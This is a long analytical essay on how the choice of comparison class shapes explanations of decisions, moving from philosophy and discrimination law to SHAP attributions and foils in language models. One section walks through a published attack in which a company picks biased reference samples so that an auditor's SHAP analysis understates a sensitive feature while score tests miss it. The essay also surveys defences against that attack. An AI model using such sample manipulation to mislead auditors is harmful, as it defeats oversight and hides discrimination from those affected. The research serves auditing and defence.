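- A consideration is a reason *for* an option, out of a set, if it explains why that option promotes some objective better than every other option in the set.
- It is a reason *against* an option, out of a set, if it explains why some other option in the set promotes an objective better.

How well an option promotes an objective doesn't depend on which alternatives it is compared with. Each objective therefore gives a single ranking, and comparisons based on that ranking must be consistent with each other. If jogging ranks above walking and walking above driving, then jogging ranks above driving. The top option in a set is also the top option in any subset that includes it.

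In the fund example, if the objective is to suit the first client, the ranking is C, A, D, B. Suitability is then a reason for A out of {A, B} or {A, B, D}, but not out of the full menu. Reasons for an option carry over from a larger set to a smaller one but not the reverse, so a client who hears that A suits her better than B can't conclude that A suits her best. Reasons against an option do carry over from a smaller set to a larger one. Because C suits her better than A, suitability counts against A in every set that contains both, no matter how many poor funds the bank adds, and the bank can avoid the objection only by leaving C out.

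How finely one divides the options also matters. Snedegar borrows the case of Professor Procrastinate, the best-qualified person to review an important book, who will probably never write the review if she accepts. Her procrastination is a reason to decline when the options are "accept" and "decline", but not when they are "decline", "accept and write" and "accept and don't write", because accepting and writing would be best. An explainer can therefore change what counts as a reason by merging two options or splitting one, without adding or removing any possibility.

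Lillehammer (2017) finds Snedegar's view serious but incomplete in *Contrastive Reasons*, a review of the book that develops it. Snedegar leaves open what objectives are and admits that he has no account of their relative importance. Lillehammer suspects that the view is circular, because objectives are supposed to settle which alternatives and reasons are relevant, but we may need to know that before we can say what the objectives are. He also questions whether all reasons involve promoting something, since keeping a promise, for instance, may be a matter of respecting a norm. Snedegar answers that options can also be ranked by how well they respect a value, but Lillehammer replies that someone who deliberates only in terms of promotion may still overlook genuine reasons of another kind.

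The suspected circularity matters in practice because a bank allowed to name its objective afterwards can choose the one that A serves best. The danger is smaller for operative reasons, since the assistant's objectives are whatever its scoring rule rewards. Identifying them may be hard, but it is an empirical question.

Snedegar's theory, however, is about justifying reasons, and only part of it carries over. For an assistant that adds up points, the links between comparisons are even tighter than he requires. Fit contributes 1 point to A's lead over D and 2 points to D's lead over B, so it must contribute 3 points to A's lead over B. But his definition of a reason for an option doesn't match how the assistant chose. Under that definition, neither fit nor commission is a reason for choosing A from the full menu, because C does better on fit and B ties with A on commission. Yet both influenced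 the assistant, which picked A as a compromise. Snedegar says that his account does not cover the weight of reasons, and a compromise can't be explained without weights.

His distinction between ignoring an option and removing it is more useful to an auditor. Suppose you want to pick the brightest of three colours, and colour A looks brighter than B only when C is next to them. A still looks brighter if you stop discussing C but leave it on the table, whereas taking C away changes the circumstances of the choice. Likewise, a bank that doesn't mention fund C leaves the assistant's options unchanged, but an auditor who reruns the assistant with only funds A and B changes them. Ignoring C and removing it give the same result if the assistant simply adds up each fund's points, but may not if it rates each fund partly by how it compares with the others.

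### Which contrast should an explainer use?

The natural choice is the foil that the questioner had in mind. It addresses what she wants to know and fits van Fraassen's theory, in which context fixes the contrast class. But the explainer can influence what she has in mind. A bank that shows funds A and B side by side will get questions about B. A critic can also manipulate the comparison by asking only about the foil that makes the bank look worst.

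To find a system's operative reasons, it seems better to look at the options it weighed. Snedegar (2019) offers some support for this in *Deliberation, reasons, and alternatives*, which argues that reasons are relative to the question a deliberation aims to resolve. But the bank could control which options the assistant weighs. Suppose the assistant first discarded every fund that scored below 3 on commission, and then ranked the rest by fit. It would discard C, weigh A, B and D, and recommend A because A fits best of the three. An explanation confined to those three would never mention commission, although commission had ruled out the best fund. A critic could make the opposite mistake by counting every fund in the system's records as one that it weighed.

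Some people would compare the decision with what usually happens. This works well for accidents and faults, but it hides anything that is wrong all the time. If the bank steers nearly every client towards high-commission funds, commission won't distinguish one client from the next. In the UK Supreme Court case *Augustine v Data Cars Limited* (2026), a minicab firm charged part-time and full-time drivers the same weekly fee, and its lawyer argued that fixed fees were standard in the industry. Lady Simler, who gave the judgment, thought this was "no more than an argument that everybody was discriminating". Whoever defines the norm can also choose a convenient period or population. A critic, for example, might choose an unusually generous year.

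Comparing the decision with the one the system ought to have made exposes failures directly. For the first client, that would be fund C, and the comparison would reveal the commission. But the bank and a critic may disagree about what the system ought to have done. The bank could say it should recommend the fund with the steadiest record, and the critic could demand one that pays no commission. When the system has done what it ought to, as it did for the second client, there is also no foil, even though commission contributed to A's score there too.

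The remaining candidate is the full menu, a set that contains every available option. Snedegar allows that some reasons, perhaps moral ones, may be relative to such a set, with options divided wherever there is a moral difference. "Run to save the child" and "stand and watch" would be separate options, but "run left foot first" and "run right foot first" would not. The full menu gives an explainer less freedom than any single foil, and it would have forced the bank to address C. But the bank can still decide what goes on the menu. It can stop offering C, or list B in ten slightly different versions so that fit decides most of the comparisons. A critic can also add funds that the bank could not have offered.

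Of these, the full menu is the best starting point for finding a system's operative reasons, provided that someone also checks how the options got onto the menu and how the system narrowed them down. But a client who wants to know whether she has a complaint may reasonably care more about the fund she ought to have been offered, so none of these principles is right for every purpose. They are also all principles for choosing between options, whereas the hardest disputes are often about which other person to compare someone with.

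### *Bostock* and the trait to hold fixed

In *Bostock v. Clayton County*, the US Supreme Court (2020) had to decide whether an employer may fire someone for being gay or transgender. Clayton County, Georgia, fired Gerald Bostock, a child welfare advocate, soon after he joined a gay softball league. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to fire people because of their sex, and doesn't mention sexual orientation. For the purposes of the case, the employers accepted that their operative reason for firing people was that they were gay or transgender, so the dispute was about whether acting on that reason was also acting because of sex.

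The majority applied a but-for test, a form of the counterfactual dependence test that changes one thing at a time. It imagined a man and a woman who are both attracted to men and are alike in every other relevant way. If the employer fires only the man, his sex made the difference. The employers replied that this comparison changes two things, because the man is gay and the woman is straight. To isolate sex, they said, one should hold orientation fixed and compare Bostock with a woman attracted to women, whom the employer would also have fired. Justice Samuel Alito made the same objection in his dissent, according to OnLabor's *Opinion Summary Bostock v Clayton County*.

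A table of the employer's policy shows why the two sides couldn't settle this by looking harder at the facts (it leaves bisexual employees aside):

| Employee | Orientation | Employer's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Man attracted to men (Bostock) | gay | fires |
| Woman attracted to men | straight | keeps |
| Woman attracted to women | gay | fires |
| Man attracted to women | straight | keeps |

Each employee has a sex, an orientation and a sex to which he or she is attracted, and any two of these determine the third. Changing Bostock's sex therefore also changes either his orientation or the sex to which he is attracted. The majority held fixed the sex to which he was attracted and let his orientation change, and the dissent did the reverse. One could also compare Bostock with a straight male colleague, but sex can't explain anything in that comparison, since both are men.

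Most of the principles for choosing a contrast help little here. Everyone agreed that the foil was keeping Bostock in his job, so looking at all the available options, or at those the employer weighed, doesn't settle the matter. The questioner's intended contrast favours the employers, since Bostock would probably have told a friend that he lost his job for being gay. The majority accepted this but replied that such "conversational conventions" do not control the legal analysis. In an earlier case, a company refused to hire mothers of young children but hired fathers. A woman it turned away might have told her friends it was because she was a mother, but the Court still found that her sex was a cause.

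The majority's arguments for its own comparison came mainly from the statute. Title VII protects individuals, so an employer who fires lesbians as well as gay men doubles its liability rather than escaping it. Sex need not be the only cause of the firing or the main one. The majority also applied the employers' method to another case. Suppose an employer hires only men as mechanics and only women as secretaries, and rejects a woman who applies to be a mechanic. The employer could say that she differs from a male applicant in two ways, her sex and her failure to conform to traditional gender roles. If non-conformity is held fixed, she must be compared with a man who applies to be a secretary, and the employer would reject him too, so by this reasoning it hasn't discriminated by sex.

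This last argument is the strongest, and it applies beyond employment law. Anyone allowed to define a composite trait and hold it fixed can hide a forbidden consideration in it. The bank could define a fund's "overall value" as its fit plus its commission, then report that commission makes no difference between funds of equal overall value. But the majority's method also has a drawback, because it counts sex as a cause of any decision under a rule that refers to sex. The employers warned that separate bathrooms and dress codes would be next. The majority answered that it was not deciding those cases, and that not every distinction injures someone in the way the statute requires.

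Both sides stated their comparisons openly and argued for them, which let readers judge the choice. Neither was using a comparison to hide its real reason. The majority found the comparison that this statute called for, and did not claim it was the one correct comparison for all purposes.

### Can one simply ask for the reason?

British law has tried to avoid some of these disputes. In *Shamoon v Chief Constable of the Royal Ulster Constabulary* (2003), a House of Lords case, a chief inspector in Northern Ireland alleged sex discrimination because she had lost responsibility for counselling staff while two male chief inspectors had kept theirs. The law required her to compare like with like. There had been complaints about her and none about the men, so at first sight the comparison failed.

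Lord Nicholls reasoned that the complaints were a material difference between her and the men only if her superiors had acted because of them. Otherwise, the men might be a fair comparison. We can't tell whether they are without first knowing why she was treated as she was. Inventing a male chief inspector with a similar record of complaints doesn't help, because nobody can say how he would have fared without answering the same question. Lord Nicholls therefore suggested that a tribunal might do better to ask for the reason directly than to argue about comparators first. *Shamoon v Chief Constable of the Royal Ulster Constabulary*, by the law firm Thompsons, notes that the decision leaves complainants less scope to choose their comparators.

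This makes matched comparison circular, because to know which cases are alike in the relevant ways, one must already know something about what moved the decision-maker. Direct evidence can avoid this problem. A memo might record that her superiors wanted a man in the role, and an auditor with access to the bank's scoring rule could see that it rewards commission. Neither kind of evidence requires a matching person or fund. Direct evidence is also better for detecting reasons that back each other up, where removing one would not have changed the decision.

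But asking directly wouldn't have settled *Bostock*, because both sides already accepted the direct answer, that the county fired Bostock for being gay. British courts meet the same problem when an employer or authority uses a criterion that has sex built into it. As the UK Supreme Court explained in *Augustine*, treatment can be on the ground of sex either because sex influenced the decision-maker, even subconsciously, or because the criterion is inherently tied to sex. A rule that refers to state pension age, at a time when men and women reached it at different ages, is inherently tied to sex whatever its author intended. Someone still has to decide which other criteria are.

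Judging how much a reason mattered also requires a comparison. Warren Augustine, the driver in that case, worked an average of 34.8 hours a week and paid the firm's fixed fee of £148, or about £4.25 an hour. He compared himself with a colleague who worked over 90 hours and so paid at most £1.64 an hour, which put Augustine at a disadvantage of at least £2.61 an hour. His disadvantage would have been only 82 pence an hour compared with a driver who worked 43.17 hours, which the courts took as the threshold for full-time work, and so paid about £3.43 an hour.

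His choice of comparator made the unfairness look larger but also gave the appeal tribunal a reason to doubt his case. Many full-time drivers were worse off than a colleague who worked 90 hours, so the tribunal could not say that part-time status was the sole ground for the treatment. Lady Simler held that at least the disadvantage measured against a 43-hour driver was on the ground of his part-time status. In her view, the hours his colleague worked beyond 43 were something to consider when setting compensation.

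## How much does the comparison group change what a model's decision is put down to?

Warren Augustine compared himself with one colleague. Software that explains an AI system's decision often compares one case with a hundred or more others, and the person running it may never have thought about which ones. A popular method divides the gap between the case's score and the average score of the others among the inputs, or features, such as income and age. Each feature's share is its attribution, and the other cases are the reference group.

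### How Shapley values divide a score

The method comes from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley asked how a team should divide its winnings when the players achieve more together than apart. He proposed imagining the players joining one at a time, noting how much each adds, and averaging this over every possible order of joining. To explain a model's score, researchers treat the features as the players and the score as the winnings. The best-known program for this is SHAP.

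Most models can't run with a feature missing, so the method fills each absent feature with its value in a reference case. To explain the score of case *x* against reference case *r*, one starts from *r* and switches its features to those of *x* one at a time, crediting each feature with the change in score when it switches. The average over all orders is the feature's attribution, φ. Since every order begins at *r* and ends at *x*, the attributions of all *d* features add up to the gap between the two scores:

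φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_d = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*r*)

With a reference group, one averages each attribution over its members, and the group's average score replaces *f*(*r*).

If the score is a simple sum, the order of switching doesn't matter, and the method gives the same result as the subtraction that divided fund A's lead between fit and commission. The order matters when features interact. Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, imagine a removals firm whose model recommends only men who are good lifters. An applicant who is both gets a score of 1. What his score is put down to depends on whom we compare him with:

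| Reference applicant | Reference score | Attribution of sex | Attribution of lifting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, good lifter | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Woman, poor lifter | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Man, poor lifter | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Man, good lifter | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, neither switch has any effect until the other has happened, so whichever comes last gets the credit, and each comes last in half of the orders.

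Half the applicants in Merrick and Taly's made-up population are men who lift well, 40% are men who don't, and 10% are women who don't. Averaged over that population, sex gets an attribution of 0.05 and lifting gets 0.45. The model would reject any woman, yet sex accounts for only a tenth of the total attribution, because women are scarce in the reference group and none of them lifts well. If all four combinations of sex and lifting ability had equal weight, sex and lifting would each get 0.375.

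The reference group can reverse an attribution's sign. *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (2025) gives an example in which the score is *x*₁ − *x*₂² and the person's *x*₂ is 4. If *x*₂ is spread evenly from 2 to 5 in the reference group, its average square is 13, and the attribution is 13 − 16 = −3. If the range is 2 to 8, the average square is 28 and the attribution is +12. With the second group, *x*₂ appears to have helped the person, although raising it still lowers the score.

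### The reference group as a contrast class

Merrick and Taly made explicit that these numbers are contrastive explanations of why the model gave this case its score rather than the scores of the reference cases. They argued that the person who wants the explanation should choose the reference cases deliberately, whereas several other methods had used a reference meant to be neutral, such as an all-black picture for a model that classifies images. For example, if grading software gives an essay a B+, the student probably wants it compared with essays that got an A−, not with every essay the software graded.

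In the counterfactual dependence test, a reference case supplies both the values that replace the applicant's own and the score that hers is compared with. If an explainer picks accepted applicants as the reference group because acceptance is the alternative outcome the client cares about, the comparison therefore also includes every other way accepted applicants tend to differ from her.

Keeping the default setting is still a choice of comparison group. In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) interpret the usual default as explaining why a case got its score rather than the average score. They point out that there may be no case with the average score. If half of a bank's applicants score close to 0 and half close to 1, nobody scores 0.5, and few applicants would think to ask why they didn't. *Rethinking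 XAI Evaluation* (2026) notes that tabular data rarely have a neutral reference point, and that using zero, the mean or the median can fundamentally change the attributions.

People who agree on the reference cases can still disagree about how to fill in absent features. One version of the method draws only on reference cases that match the applicant on the features already present. Merrick and Taly object that this can credit a feature the model doesn't use. If the removals firm's model hired all men and did not use lifting ability, this version would still give lifting half the credit, because in their population good lifters are always men. The other version draws on the whole reference group, which avoids that result but creates impossible people, such as the teenage grandmothers mentioned in Watson's *Rational Shapley Values* (2022). Kumar and colleagues consider both versions seriously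 flawed. They cite work by Slack and others, who built models that discriminate against real people but not on the unreal combinations of features that the explanation program feeds them.

### One low score, three leading reasons

Merrick and Taly also tested how much the reference group matters on real data. They trained a model on US census records to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, and picked a person with an unusually high level of education whom the model nevertheless scored at only about 0.06. They compared this person with others in the data one at a time, then had a program sort the comparisons into five clusters with similar attributions:

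| Reference cases | Share of data | Average score | Capital gain | Education | Marital status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 100% | 0.24 | −0.03 | −0.01 | −0.10 |
| Cluster 1 | 10.2% | 0.67 | −0.01 | −0.15 | −0.28 |
| Cluster 2 | 55.3% | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.01 |
| Cluster 3 | 4.4% | 0.99 | −0.70 | −0.06 | −0.12 |
| Cluster 4 | 28.0% | 0.31 | 0.00 | +0.08 | −0.21 |
| Cluster 5 | 2.1% | 0.67 | +0.01 | −0.47 | −0.14 |

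The table leaves out age and family relationship, which never had the largest attribution except in Cluster 2, where all the attributions were tiny.

The main reason for the low score is marital status, capital gain or education, depending on which cluster the person is compared with. Education counts slightly in their favour when they are compared with Cluster 4 and heavily against them when they are compared with Cluster 5. Sampling error can't explain these differences, since the widest 95% confidence interval in the whole analysis was about ±0.01. None of these attributions is a mistake. Someone who told this person "the model scored you low because of your education" would be reporting a correct calculation about 2.1% of the data.

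The clusters exaggerate how easily one could find such differences by chance. The program grouped reference cases by the attributions they produced, so it was bound to find groups with different attributions. Merrick and Taly did this to reveal patterns hidden by the overall average. A provider or critic who wanted a particular answer could run the same search, keep the most convenient cluster, and look for a respectable way to describe its members.

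An accidental choice of comparison group can change the attributions just as much. One existing method draws reference values evenly from the whole range of each feature. For this person, it attributes −0.79 to capital gain and almost nothing to anything else. More than 90% of people in the data have no capital gains, but a value drawn evenly from the range is almost never zero, so the method compares this person with made-up people who almost all have capital gains.

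A different reference group doesn't always change the leading reason. For a high-income borrower whom a model of Lending Club loans rejected, Merrick and Taly compared the score with those of all applicants, and then with those of accepted applicants only:

| Feature | Against all applicants | Against accepted applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Recently opened accounts | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Address | 0.03 | 0.04 |
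| Debt-to-income ratio | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Credit score | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Income | 0.00 | 0.02 |

The model predicts loan default, so positive numbers count against the borrower. Recently opened accounts are the largest factor in both comparisons, but they explain roughly three quarters of the gap in one and half in the other. Credit score, income and debt appear to matter only when the borrower is compared with people who got loans, which is presumably the comparison a rejected applicant has in mind. A bank that wanted to say income played no part could use the default comparison group instead.

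### How an average can hide the main reason

Comparing a case with the whole dataset can also hide a reason, because the attributions are averaged. Merrick and Taly's third model predicted how many bicycles people would rent in a given hour. It predicted 210 rentals for 9 p.m. on a day in May 2012. Against the whole dataset, temperature had an average attribution of 47 rentals and the hour of day only 3. But the hour had the largest attribution in more than 60% of the individual comparisons.

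The individual attributions had cancelled out. The time of day added 140 rentals relative to one cluster of quiet periods, which averaged 28, and subtracted 247 relative to a cluster of busy ones, which averaged 375. Someone who saw only the average would conclude that the time of day barely mattered. Age could cancel out in the same way if a model favoured the middle-aged over the young and the old over the middle-aged. A middle-aged applicant's age would then help her against younger applicants and hurt her against older ones, and the average might be near zero.

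Merrick and Taly advise checking how much the individual attributions vary before relying on their average. An auditor needs to do this even if the provider is honest, because the reference group here is as representative as it could be.

### Choosing reference cases to fool an auditor

Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues (2022), in *Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling*, studied what a company could achieve by deliberately choosing the reference cases. In their scenario, an auditor finds that a company's model gives one group, say women, lower scores than men on average. The company replies that the model doesn't use sex and that other features explain the gap. This could be true. If a job involves carrying heavy loads, a model that considers only strength will still favour men.

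To check, the auditor wants to divide the gap among the features, with women as the cases to explain and men as the reference group. A large attribution for sex would stop the company from deploying the model. The company shares the scores of everyone in its data, but for privacy reasons it shares the full records of only a sample of women and a sample of men, and it chooses both samples. The auditor can query the model, calculate the attributions, and check whether the scores in each sample look like a random draw from the scores she already has.

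The company could draw samples at random until one happened to flatter it, but that works poorly because the averages hardly move. Laberge and colleagues have it do the following:

1. Draw the sample of women honestly.
2. Calculate, for every man *j* in the data, the attribution φⱼ that sex would get if he were the only reference case.
3. Give each man a weight ωⱼ, so that men who make sex look unimportant are more likely to enter the sample.
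4. Keep the weighted distribution of scores close to the true one, so that the auditor's tests don't detect the change.
5. Draw the sample of men using these weights.

The weights come from minimising

β Σ ωⱼφⱼ + λ*W*

Here β is +1 or −1, matching the sign of the honest attribution, so that a smaller total makes the feature look less important. *W* measures how far the scores must move to turn the true distribution into the weighted one, and λ sets how much the company cares about being caught. The company tries many values of λ and keeps the weights that shrink the attribution most while rarely setting off the tests.

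Changing the comparison group can change the attribution even when the scores stay the same. Suppose a firm hires anyone with a driving licence and also any man who lifts well, and it rejects a woman who lifts well but has no licence. Compared with a man who lifts well and has no licence, her sex accounts for the whole difference. Compared with a man who lifts well and has a licence, sex and the licence each account for half, because either would have been enough to get him hired. Both men have a score of 1, so an auditor who sees only scores can't tell them apart. The firm can therefore halve the attribution to sex by replacing men of the first kind with men of the second in the comparison group.

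The attack depends on such interactions. If the model added a fixed number of points for being a man, sex would receive the same attribution in every comparison between a woman and a man, and the company would gain nothing by choosing which man to compare her with.

Laberge and colleagues ran 46 attacks on models trained on four datasets, with samples of 200:

| Dataset | Sensitive feature | Median fall in its attribution |
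|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (criminal records) | Race | about 90% |
| Marketing (bank customers) | Age | about 90% |
| Adult Income (census) | Gender | about 50% |
| Communities (crime rates) | Share of white residents | about 50% |

In one attack on the census data, gender went from having the most negative attribution to ranking sixth. Redrawing honest samples for the same amount of computing time had a much smaller effect.

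The auditor used two tests, one comparing the whole distribution of scores in a sample with the true distribution and the other comparing only the averages. Both consistently missed the manipulation because they examined only the scores, which the company had taken care to preserve. The tests were properly calibrated, wrongly flagging honest samples 3.8% to 5.0% of the time, within the 5% that the auditor had allowed.

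The attack changes only the explanation of the gap between women and men and doesn't hide the gap itself, which the auditor has already measured from the full set of scores. It also needs quite favourable conditions: the company supplies the sample, the auditor knows little about the rest of the data beyond the scores, and the company can calculate attributions for its whole dataset. Laberge and colleagues designed the attack for the version of the method that fills in absent features without matching, which most of the SHAP program uses. They mainly studied hiding one feature at a time, with preliminary results for several.

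The simplest defence is for the auditor to draw the reference cases herself, or to calculate the attributions on all the data, so that the company selects nothing. If privacy rules prevent both, she could ask for the distributions of other features as well as of the scores. In the driving licence example, she would then see that the sample contained too many men with licences. A company that expected this could try to preserve those distributions too, but each additional match would further limit which cases it could choose.

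### When a narrower group reveals more

A critic could also use Laberge's method. Reversing the sign of β would select reference cases that make sex look more important instead of less. Critics seldom have a company's full data, but sometimes enough is public for them to choose a comparison group.

Watson's study of COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, shows how hard it can be to judge the choice of comparison group. Watson trained a model to imitate COMPAS and examined the 264 defendants with the highest predicted risk, 94% of whom were African American. He compared them first with all defendants, then with 356 people aged 33 or under who had at least one prior offence but scored in the lower half for risk. The gap between Black and white defendants in how much the explanations attributed to race was significantly larger with the narrower group. That group is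 a sensible contrast for a young defendant with a record who wonders why others like him scored lower, and a comparison with all defendants would have understated the role of race.

Watson's general rule for choosing groups is more open to abuse. The rule is to calculate attributions for several candidate groups and choose the group that gives the asker the highest expected reward. In Watson's example, a defendant thinking of suing gains 5 units if the program is biased and loses 1 if it isn't, so attributions that suggest bias make suing look more rewarding. Choosing a group this way, after seeing the results, encourages the kind of selection that makes an explanation misleading. The defendant could avoid this by choosing a group before seeing any attributions.

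Watson also explained a medical model's prediction of how diabetes would progress in two imaginary patients with identical data, one willing to cut fat and the other willing to cut carbohydrates. Watson compared each patient with a different reference group. Body mass index outranked blood pressure for one patient (95 to 29), and blood pressure outranked body mass index for the other (67 to 43). Each explanation might be useful to the patient who received it. But if a doctor gave a patient only one and called it the reason for the prediction, the patient would have no way of knowing that the other existed.

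### What has changed since 2022

Researchers now often treat an attribution's dependence on the reference group as something to report. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls this dependence correct behaviour, and a failure only if the researcher doesn't state the reference or claims that the result is canonical. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) says that an attribution can't be interpreted without its reference, because changing the reference changes the question. *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) describes a tool for explaining network intrusion alerts and states that its reference group is records of benign traffic.

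This kind of disclosure would help against someone who quietly uses accepted applicants as the comparison group instead of all applicants. It wouldn't have stopped Laberge's company, which truthfully said that its reference cases were men but not how it had picked them.

Even honest sampling of reference cases leaves more room for selection than one might expect. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) explained the same predictions five times, each time with a new set of 100 reference cases. For a neural network on a credit dataset of 45,000 records, two runs disagreed about the most important feature in 42.9% of comparisons. On two smaller datasets, the feature that usually ranked first did so about 96% of the time. The program also samples the combinations of features it tries, so Hwang and colleagues don't attribute all of the disagreement to the reference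 cases.

The attributions changed little, but several features had such similar values that a slight change was enough to reorder them. People often receive explanations as a short list of top reasons, so a bank could rerun its program until the awkward feature dropped off a client's list and then report that run. Its reference cases would pass any test of representativeness, because the bank did draw them at random. This kind of selection barely helped Laberge's company, which needed to shrink an average over many people, but it may be enough for a letter to one client.

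A stable answer is not necessarily the right one. Hwang and colleagues found that repeated runs agreed much more closely when they condensed the reference group into a few typical cases. On the credit data, however, the top three features then often differed from those found with the full group, because the program was consistently comparing against a slightly different group.

*RelShap* (2026) reports that choosing between a model's training data and the full dataset as reference data has a negligible effect when the two have similar distributions. This is compatible with the results above, and the paper also says that skewed or manipulated reference data can distort explanations badly. A large representative sample can be a safe reference even though small draws from it give different explanations.

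Standard quality scores may not show which reference is better. In *OperatorSHAP* (2026), a study of models that simulate physical systems, two references scored about equally well on faithfulness to the model but produced very different attributions for the same sample. Fixing the reference group also leaves other choices open. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) shows that simple decisions about encoding the data, such as how to transform a continuous feature or represent a category, can change how important each feature appears.

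### How well the defences work

The most detailed recent test of defences concerns a neighbouring problem. Lafargue, Monteiro and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness*, had a company choose a sample to improve a fairness ratio, the rate of favourable decisions in the worse-off group divided by the rate in the better-off group. Regulators often want at least 0.8. A supervisor with access to all the data then applied seven tests of whether the sample was representative, some of which compared people's features as well as their outcomes. These were the highest ratios the company reached without failing any test:

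| Dataset | True ratio | Sample of 10% | Sample of 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census income (Adult) | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Income (INC) | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Travel time (TRA) | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Bank account fraud (BAF) | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

Larger samples constrained the company more, and Lafargue and colleagues consider sample size the most effective safeguard. They also recommend combining several tests, keeping access to the full data and not letting the audited party choose freely. Even with the larger sample, the company could reach 0.8 on three of the seven datasets they studied. This assumes that the company knew which tests to expect, which they consider reasonable.

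Another approach is to prevent the provider from controlling the random draw. In *ExpProof*, Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025) have the provider commit cryptographically to its model, and to the settings of its explanation program unless those are public. The provider and the customer each contribute a random number, and the two numbers together determine the comparison points, so neither side can control them. The provider then proves that it calculated the explanation correctly, without revealing the model. In their tests on neural networks, producing a proof took at most 1.5 minutes and checking one took 0.12 seconds.

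This would prevent a bank from rerunning its program until it liked the result. But Yadav and colleagues built the system for LIME, a method that generates artificial points around the customer's data. To use the system with a reference group, the provider would also have to commit to the records it draws from, and someone would have to check that those records were complete.

Making explanations less sensitive to the reference set may also help. *GroupSegment-SHAP* (2026), a method for data that change over time, scores groups of related features rather than single ones. Its attributions stayed similar when the researchers changed the reference set ten times for one test case in each of four datasets. However, they didn't choose the sets to mislead, and a coarse group can also hide which of its features mattered.

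Neither Lafargue's tests nor Yadav's proofs have been tested against Laberge's attack on attributions. Both also concern how to draw cases from a given population, but the explanation in the census example depended on which population was used. A bank could choose all applicants over accepted ones because it knew that income would then disappear from the explanation, and still commit to a complete set of records, draw from it fairly and prove every calculation. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) describes how providers can also select among counterfactual explanations. Attributions for a language model's output also need something to compare the output with.

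## Does the choice of alternative change the reasons found in language models?

A language model writes by scoring every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary and choosing one of the high scorers. Each token it writes is therefore chosen over tens of thousands of foils, far more than in the bank's list of four funds. A researcher who edits the prompt to test whether a consideration mattered also has to choose a comparison, by deciding whether to delete the consideration, negate it or swap it for another. If the prompt lists options, whoever wrote the list has already fixed much of the contrast class.

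### One output, several foils

Early work on foils for text models concerned classifiers, which choose from a short fixed list. Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability*, studied a model that read short biographies and picked one of 27 professions. Such a model condenses the biography into a list of numbers, *h*, and scores each profession by multiplying *h* by that profession's weights, *w*. The fact beats the foil exactly when

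(*w*_fact − *w*_foil) · *h* > 0

Anything in *h* that adds equally to both scores drops out, just as commission dropped out of the comparison between funds A and B.

Jacovi and colleagues then masked the names and pronouns in each biography. They added together the probabilities that the model gave to the predicted occupation and the alternative, and measured how much the predicted occupation's share of that total fell. When the model had predicted "paralegal", the share fell by an average of 10.5 percentage points when the alternative was "attorney" and by 0.02 points when it was "composer". About 90% of the paralegals in the data were women, and most of the attorneys were men. Someone who reported only the comparison with composers could truthfully say that names and pronouns made almost no difference.

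That foil probably works differently from fund B. Paralegals and composers don't need to have anything in common. If a biography describes legal work, the model will prefer "paralegal" to "composer" whatever one masks, so no single consideration appears to matter. A provider that can't find a foil that matches the chosen answer on the awkward consideration could therefore look for one that is much worse on everything else. Changing the foil can also reverse the direction of an effect. When the model predicted "physician", names and pronouns on average favoured that answer over "professor" but counted against it when the foil was "nurse".

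Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, extended the idea to models that generate text. In their simplest method, they erase one input token at a time and see what happens to the scores of the target (the token the model chose) and the foil:

contribution of token *i* = (target's score − target's score without *i*) − (foil's score − foil's score without *i*)

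In one of their examples, GPT-2 completes "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". The scores below are invented to show the arithmetic:

| Input | "barking" | "crying" | "walking" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full sentence | 6 | 3 | 4 |
| Without "dog" | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Without "stop" | 3 | 0 | 4 |

Against "crying", "dog" contributes (6 − 2) − (3 − 3) = 4 and "stop" contributes (6 − 3) − (3 − 0) = 0. Against "walking", "dog" contributes 1 and "stop" contributes 3. Yin and Neubig found the same pattern in GPT-2. The word "dog" explained why the model chose "barking" rather than "crying", since dogs seldom cry, and "stop" explained why it chose "barking" rather than "walking", since people seldom want to stop a dog from walking.

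Yin and Neubig checked the method on pairs of sentences in which grammar determines the right word. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", for instance, "teenagers" rules out "herself". Explanations with a foil generally identified the decisive word better than explanations without one, which sometimes did no better than random scores. Yin and Neubig also asked ten graduate students in machine learning to guess which of two words GPT-2 had predicted. The students were right 61.4% of the time with no explanation, 63.1% with an erasure explanation without a foil, and 64.6% with an erasure explanation with one. Adding a foil had a much larger effect on their opinion of the explanations, which they rated useful 46.5% of the time without a foil and 64.9% with one.

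A vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens may offer fewer distinct reasons than its size suggests. When Yin and Neubig tried 10,000 foils for common words, the foils fell into groups that drew on similar evidence, so choosing a foil often amounts to choosing a group. For the target "black", one group consisted mostly of colours and another mostly of nationalities and places.

Researchers now use such comparisons to debug models. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked why small models in the Qwen3 family wrote a wrong token rather than one that would have led to a correct answer. In one case, the prompt asked for a Shakespearean travel itinerary without commas, but the model wrote a comma after "golden halls" instead of the foil, "and". The analysis showed that the smallest model had given too little weight to the instruction about commas.

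Tan and colleagues also checked whether their choice of foil affected the results. For each of 12 failures they tried three other foils, and on average 7.51 of the ten input tokens that had contributed most stayed in the top ten. They conclude that plausible foils give stable results. But the sample is small, and about a quarter of the list changed even though they weren't choosing foils to change it. They also didn't test foils as remote as Jacovi's composers.

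### Deleting a consideration or swapping it

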